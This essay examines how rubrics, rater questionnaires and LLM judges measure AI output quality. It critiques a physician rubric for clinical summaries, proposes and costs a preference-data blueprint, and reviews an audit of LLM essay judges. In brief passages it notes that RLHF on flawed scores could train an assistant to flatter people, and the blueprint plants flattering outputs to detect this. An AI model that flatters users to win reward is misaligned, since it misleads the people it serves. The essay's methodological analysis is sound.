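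Eight of the items have five-point scales with a written anchor for every point. The best anchors describe things a rater can count. For thoroughness, a 5 means the summary omits nothing pertinent, and a 3 means it omits exactly one pertinent thing. Other anchors combine two qualities. To earn a 5 for citations, a summary must cite every statement correctly and put the statements in order of relevance.

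Three senior physicians then tested the form until they agreed on its wording. All three had sat on the panel that wrote it, so their agreement is weak evidence that other doctors would understand the items the same way.

For the main study, the team produced 200 summaries, half with GPT-4o and half with two smaller models. It told the models to make mistakes in many of them, so that quality would vary widely. Seven physicians made 779 evaluations, which took the junior ones a median of 11 minutes each. The headline results look strong, but most of them support less than they seem to:

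| Check | Reported result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | Intraclass correlation 0.867 | Applies to the average of several raters |
| Internal consistency | Cronbach's alpha 0.879 | Probably also measures agreement between raters |
| Structure | Four factors, 58% of the variance | Two factors are almost entirely one item each |
| Known groups | Best and worst summaries differ (p < 0.001) | The gap was very wide by design |

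With five raters, we can run the Spearman-Brown formula backwards to find the reliability of a single rater:

0.867 / (5 − 4 × 0.867) = 0.57

This is below COSMIN's minimum of 0.70, so a hospital that has one doctor check each summary can't rely on the headline figure. This version of the coefficient also ignores differences in severity. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.575 overall, but 0.394 for accuracy and 0.146 for comprehensibility. The comprehensibility figure is low partly because almost every summary was clear, which left little variation for raters to agree about.

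The figure for internal consistency is harder to explain. The paper gives a Cronbach's alpha for each item separately, but a single item can't be consistent with itself, so those figures must compare raters. The overall alpha probably does too. The largest eigenvalue of the correlations between the eight graded items is 2.648, which limits alpha across those items to

(8/7) × (1 − 1/2.648) = 0.71

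The paper also calls its factor analysis confirmatory, but the published output comes from an exploratory one, so the analysis didn't test a predicted structure. To test known-groups validity, the team compared GPT-4o under clean instructions with smaller models told to make mistakes, a difference that even a crude instrument should detect.

The study reports no retest, no comparison of how different groups of doctors interpret the items, and no test of whether scores fall when one more error is deliberately added. It also doesn't connect the scores to patients' care. A developer of preference data who published as much as this study does would still be well ahead of common practice.

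Other hospitals may want to adapt the form. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a September 2025 pilot in which a surgical team used a modified version. By FDA's reasoning, evidence for the original form may not apply to a modified one.

### Other instruments, and what developers train on

Most newer instruments ask users about their experience of a chatbot. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, asked 193 people how reliable an AI's outputs seemed. The scale's ten items, half worded positively and half negatively, cover accuracy, sources, coherence, deceptive presentation and whether the model accepts correction. People finished in about four minutes, and alpha was 0.87. Müller and colleagues state that they measured perceived reliability and have not compared the scores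 with any objective count of errors. Their evidence that the items are clear comes from the people who administered the scale, 87.2% of whom found them clear.

*Chatbot Rating Scale (CHARS)* reports a larger project in which 979 people rated 36 health chatbots on 25 items. Its developers expected five dimensions but found three: design, user experience and functionality. Because these dimensions describe a whole product, the scale would be of little use for choosing between two outputs.

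An instrument can also fail in a new setting. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) tested its questionnaire on chatbots' personalities in a second domain and found no stable factor structure. Alpha was 0.96 for agreeableness but only 0.22 for assertiveness.

All three are tools for evaluation, though the PDSQI-9 has come closer than the other two to being used in training. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, used the physicians' scores to train language models to judge summaries, but did not train the models that write them. Training raised the agreement of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the physicians from 0.332 to 0.560. The best judge, o3-mini, reached 0.818 with five worked examples and no such training.

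Other researchers do train models directly on rubric scores, without validating the rubric first. In *MedUPS* (2026), a language model gives each answer to a medical question 0, 1 or 2 on four criteria, and the reward is

reward = (3 × correct + specific + 2 × grounded + complete) / 14

The researchers chose the weights in advance and did not test others. Under these weights, a wrong diagnosis that is suitably specific and well supported by the notes earns (2 + 4) / 14 = 0.43. A correct diagnosis that gets no credit on the other three criteria earns the same score, 6 / 14. Such cases may be rare, and the weights may be sensible, but nobody has checked whether doctors would agree that the two diagnoses deserve equal scores.

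### A blueprint for advice from an assistant

A developer could combine the strengths of these examples in an instrument for a general assistant. The design proposed below is untested. It covers advice on practical problems, such as the request from the person who lost their job, but not code or mathematics, where a program can often check the result.

- **Construct:** how much an output would help the person who asked to deal with their problem over the next month.
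- **Context of use:** adults in one country who write in English about work, money, housing or paperwork. Trained raters judge the outputs, and the developer uses their answers to train a reward model and compare releases.

Raters answer one question about each pair of outputs: "Which output would leave this person better off a month from now?" The options run from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle and a separate button for "I don't know enough to judge". "Much better" means the person would lose something important by getting the other output. "Slightly better" means they would lose only a little time or comfort.

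On a subsample, other raters score single outputs on five items:

| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the worst error in this output? | One that could cost the person money, health or a legal right | One that wouldn't change what they do | None found |
| What is the most important thing missing? | Something they need in order to act in time | Something useful but not urgent | Nothing |
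| Could the person tell what to do first? | It suggests no action | It suggests actions in no clear order | It gives a clear first action |
| How does it treat the person's situation? | Belittles it | Ignores it | Acknowledges it |
| How much could you cut without losing anything useful? | More than half | A noticeable part | Almost nothing |

The five scores form a composite, since an output can be accurate and cold, or warm and wrong. They show what the comparisons reward. If different raters supply the two kinds of answers, nobody feels bound to choose the output they have just scored higher. The developer can then fit

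log(P(A chosen) / P(B chosen)) = Σ wₖ(Aₖ − Bₖ)

where Aₖ and Bₖ are the two outputs' scores on item k and wₖ is the weight that raters' choices imply. Suppose the weight is 1.2 for errors and 0.3 for the treatment of the person. If output A is one point worse on errors and two points better on treatment, the log odds are −1.2 + 0.6 = −0.6, and raters choose it 35% of the time. The developer can ask people who have recently sought such advice whether they would make the same trade.

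Before collecting any data, the developer interviews 40 people in two rounds, revising the items in between. Some interviewees should be raters and some should be people who have recently lost a job or faced a similar problem. The interviews would probably expose a gap in the third item. An output that opens with a question about whether the person resigned or was laid off may be the best one, but it suggests no action. To close the gap, the manual could count a necessary question as a clear first action.

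During collection, the software randomises which output appears first and the order of the five items. Each rater also sees some pairs again in a later session, without warning and with the sides swapped. Every rater scores the same four outputs, each to a different prompt: one sound, one with a planted error, one padded and one that flatters the user. Like anchoring vignettes, these show how raters differ in severity. Four outputs give only a rough estimate, but each rater also scores about 30 others that two other raters score, and this overlap links the whole pool.

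Three raters per output should be enough. *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* had people rate AI answers about kidney disease and reported a single-rater reliability of 0.65 for accuracy and 0.55 for empathy. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging three such raters would raise reliability to 0.85 for accuracy and 0.79 for empathy.

The scoring manual also has to specify how to handle items a rater can't judge. FDA warns against replacing a missing answer with the person's average on the other items when some items are harder than others. Its example is a patient who walks across the bedroom easily and skips the question about jogging. Similarly, if a rater finds an output clear and considerate but doesn't know benefit law, those ratings should not count toward its accuracy score. Someone who knows benefit law should score accuracy instead.

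Finally, an employment lawyer or benefits adviser checks a sample of outputs, including those the reward model scores highest, and the developer asks users a month later what they did and how it turned out. This table sets the design against FDA's eight components:

| | Evidence in the blueprint | Can present methods meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Type of assessment | Raters judge what is visible in the text; users report their own outcomes | Yes |
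| B. Coverage | Interviews with advice seekers; review by advisers | Yes for this narrow context, not for everything an assistant does |
| C. Administration | Manual, practice items, identical screens | Yes |
| D. Understanding | 40 cognitive interviews | Yes |
| E. Scoring | Stated composite; implied weights compared with users' priorities | Partly, since priorities vary by person and problem |
| F. Other influences | Random order; padded and flattering outputs; tests for DIF | Partly, since nobody can test every influence |
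| G. Measurement error | Hidden repeats; shared outputs; three raters per scored output | Yes |
| H. Link to what matters | Expert checks; follow-up after a month | Partly, since outcomes are slow and have many causes |

Components F and H are the hardest because training changes the outputs. A new model may produce a style of flattery that the shared outputs don't include, so the developer has to repeat those checks on every major release.

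### What the blueprint would cost

Suppose 500 raters each make 200 comparisons, for 100,000 in all. Assume that a rater costs $30 an hour including fees, and takes four minutes to make a comparison and five to score one output. Assume also that research staff cost $80 an hour and experts $150. Real rates vary a great deal, so the proportions matter more than the totals.

| Part | Amount | Cost |
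|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100,000 at $2 | $200,000 |
| Hidden repeats (5%) | 5,000 at $2 | $10,000 |
| Shared outputs (2%) | 2,000 scorings at $2.50 | $5,000 |
| Five items on a subsample | 5,000 outputs × 3 raters at $2.50 | $37,500 |
| Cognitive interviews | 40 at $270 | $10,800 |
| Expert checks | 300 outputs at $50 | $15,000 |
| Follow-up of users | 1,000 people | $47,500 |
| Statistician | Three months | $45,000 |
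| **Total** | | **$370,800** |

For each interview, the developer pays the participant $30 and uses three hours of staff time. For the follow-up, the developer pays 2,000 users $10 each to take part and expects half of them to answer a month later for another $20 each. Three raters score the output that each of those 1,000 respondents received. A sample of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.09 between scores and outcomes. The results could still be misleading if the people with the worst outcomes are the ones who don't answer.

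The checks add 85% to the cost of the comparisons, but only the repeats and shared outputs, which account for $15,000 of that, have to grow with the dataset. For a million comparisons, the same design would add about 15%. Developers could also share the fixed costs. FDA encourages competing companies to develop measures together and let others use them, and a common set of items for practical advice would reveal few commercial secrets.

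Junior physicians needed 11 minutes to complete each PDSQI-9 evaluation, so 100,000 evaluations would take more than 18,000 hours of doctors' time. With expert raters, it is sensible to collect fewer judgements and check them more carefully.

A developer with little money could start with a minimum version:

- a written construct and context of use, random order, and an "I don't know" button, all of which cost almost nothing;
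- 12 cognitive interviews, for about $3,200;
- hidden repeats of 2% of comparisons, for $4,000;
- 100 pairs in which one output contains a planted error, each judged by ten people, for $2,000.

This comes to about $9,200, or less than 5% of the cost of the comparisons. It would show whether people understand the question, how often they contradict themselves, and whether they notice serious mistakes. It can't show whether users were better off, or whether the question means the same to every group of raters, because testing that takes several items.

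### What the documentation should report

Even an inexpensive check is of little use to outsiders if the developer doesn't describe it. Medicine has a checklist for such descriptions. *COSMIN reporting guideline for studies on measurement properties of patient-reported outcome measures* (Gagnier, Tavares de Arruda and colleagues, 2025) lists 31 items that apply to any study of a questionnaire and 37 that apply only to particular properties, such as reliability. A companion document explains each item and gives examples of good reporting, according to *Cosmin reporting guideline for studies on measurement properties of patient-reported outcome measures* (Tavares de Arruda, Terwee and colleagues, 2026), which describes the translation of both documents into Brazilian Portuguese.

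Researchers have already used the guideline for a measure outside its scope. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale for Nurses*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire that asks nurses how well they understand and use generative AI. They acknowledge that the guideline didn't fully apply, but used its items on content, structure, consistency, reliability and comparison with a criterion.

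The same division between general and specific items would work for a preference dataset:

| Every dataset reports | A dataset reports for each property, or writes "not tested" |
|---|---|
| The construct and the context of use | Interviews: how many people, what they misunderstood, what changed |
| The exact question, options, instructions and screen | Repeat agreement: number of pairs, interval, results by topic |
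| Who the raters were, what they earned and what they believed their answers were for | Agreement between raters, before and after any filtering |
| How outputs were generated, paired and ordered | Severity: how raters overlapped and how far they differed |
| Every rule for removing answers, and how many it removed | DIF: groups, items, method and size of the effect |
| Individual answers with anonymous rater numbers | Validity: the comparisons planned in advance and all their results |

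The individual answers are the most valuable entry, because other researchers can use them to run checks that the developer skipped. NVIDIA's published rule for combining answers is a good example of the fifth row. An entry of "not tested" is also useful, because it keeps readers from assuming that an unmentioned property is fine.

A developer may have good reasons to withhold some of this. Rater numbers linked to age, location and opinions could identify people, and publishing the planted errors would let later models train on them. Developers could reduce these risks, for example by reporting ages in broad bands and keeping a set of test pairs private.

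### Clinical questionnaires that fall short

Medicine often fails to meet its own standards, so AI developers might ask why they should adopt them. In the diabetes review, only about 15 of the 54 disease-specific questionnaires had sufficient content validity.

Reviewers can at least identify weak instruments. *A COSMIN systematic review of generic patient-reported outcome measures in Switzerland* rates each study's methods, from "very good" to "inadequate", separately from its result, so a good result from a poor study counts for little. If reviewers assessed preference datasets this way, many datasets would get no rating for retest reliability or invariance, because their developers collected no data on either.

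Poor questionnaires can do more harm in RLHF than in drug trials, which weakens a stronger version of the objection, that AI can do without good questionnaires because medicine has developed useful drugs with poor ones. A randomised trial gives both groups the same questionnaire, so vague items make both groups' scores noisier and usually make a real benefit harder to detect. RLHF pushes a model towards whatever the score rewards, even when the score is wrong, so a flaw that would somewhat reduce a trial's statistical power could train an assistant to flatter people.

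### Whether better feedback makes a better model

The most serious objection is that nobody knows how much any of this would improve a trained model. Ghafouri and colleagues argue for screening but show only that it changes labels. Developers have also trained useful reward models on answers that would fail several clinical standards.

An experiment could settle the matter for one kind of task. A developer would spend the same budget on two datasets, one with as many comparisons as possible and the other with fewer comparisons but tested wording, hidden repeats and shared outputs. The developer would then train a model on each dataset and have experts check the models' outputs without knowing which model produced them. Agreement with held-out answers would be a poor test, because screening removes difficult answers and can make the rest easier to predict.

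Suppose the better feedback reduced the share of outputs with a serious error from 15% to 10%. Experts would need to check about 680 outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting this reduction. At $50 per output, checking both models would cost about $68,000, which is small compared with the cost of the comparisons. If the models did equally well, developers would have good reason to save the full set of checks for evaluation, where a misleading score can lead them to release the wrong model.

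Until someone runs such an experiment, the case for screening training data rests on indirect evidence. The case is strongest for errors that raters share, which more data can't average out, and weakest for independent errors.

### Whether AI judges can replace the raters

Developers may soon need much less human feedback. Programs can already check many answers in code and mathematics, and language models can judge the rest cheaply. Croxford and colleagues report that their best language model judge took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents for an evaluation that took a physician about 10 minutes. At that price, judging both outputs in 100,000 comparisons would cost $10,000 instead of the $200,000 in the blueprint.

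Replacing human raters with language models doesn't remove the measurement problem. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested language models with the methods that exam boards use on human examiners. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam, and eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English school essays. Each model scored each essay at least three times. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting the data.

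| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Severity | On a scale of 0–1000, average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 below it |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.47 to 0.56 for all twelve judges on the Portuguese essays |
| Repeatability | One or two scorings were enough to reach 0.80 |
| Accuracy | The best judge came closer than a second trained person on one of four English essay sets |
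| New versions | All five changes of version shifted severity, by 19 to 133 points |

The judges' correlations with human scores were almost the same, so a developer who checked only correlations would have missed the 219-point range in severity. Two trained people scored every English essay and differed by at most 1% of the scale on average, while the range across the judges was 15% to 33%. A range across eleven judges is naturally wider than a gap between two people, but the judges' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times the one implied by the human pair.

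Scoring an essay several times made a judge's average steadier but did not make it accurate, much as asking one human rater four times does not change how severely that person scores.

Correcting for severity did not significantly change which judges agreed best with people. Sunkavalli's planned analysis suggested that the judges showed at least as strong a halo effect as people did. But when the judges and people scored the same essays on the same criteria, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli leaves open whether judges or people show the stronger effect. Asking about each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the judges' halo.

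The remedies are familiar too. Subtracting a judge's average error on 100 essays with human scores reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. For the most severe of the cheap judges, it also changed who passed at a cut-off of 600:

| Share of all essays | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the human reference, failed by the judge | 56% | 10% |
| Failed by the human reference, passed by the judge | 1% | 16% |

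After the correction, the judge still disagreed with the reference on about a quarter of the essays. The reference is also imperfect, because it came from websites that mark practice essays without naming the markers. But the English essays, each rated by two trained raters, led to the same broad conclusions about severity and accuracy.

These results concern student essays, and newer models than the ones in the audit may judge better. How much the results matter for training also depends on how the developer uses the scores. If one judge scores every output to a prompt, the best output still ranks first when the judge's severity is constant. Severity matters when the developer sets a minimum score or changes judges partway through. On two of the four English essay sets, the judges also tended to score weak essays more leniently than strong ones, which would shrink the score gap that training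 relies on.

With an AI judge, a developer might therefore collect a few thousand careful human scores instead of 100,000 quick comparisons, use some to choose and correct the judge, and keep the rest to test it. The scoring task still needs a clear question, written anchors and hidden repeats, because any mistake the human scorers share will pass into every score the judge gives.

The developer must also rescore a fixed set of outputs whenever the judge changes. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays scored by both versions were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest took about 100. The provider withdrew one of the twelve judges, Claude Sonnet 4, between the Portuguese and English parts of the study. A developer who had stored that model's scores for a fixed set could still have put its replacement on the same scale.
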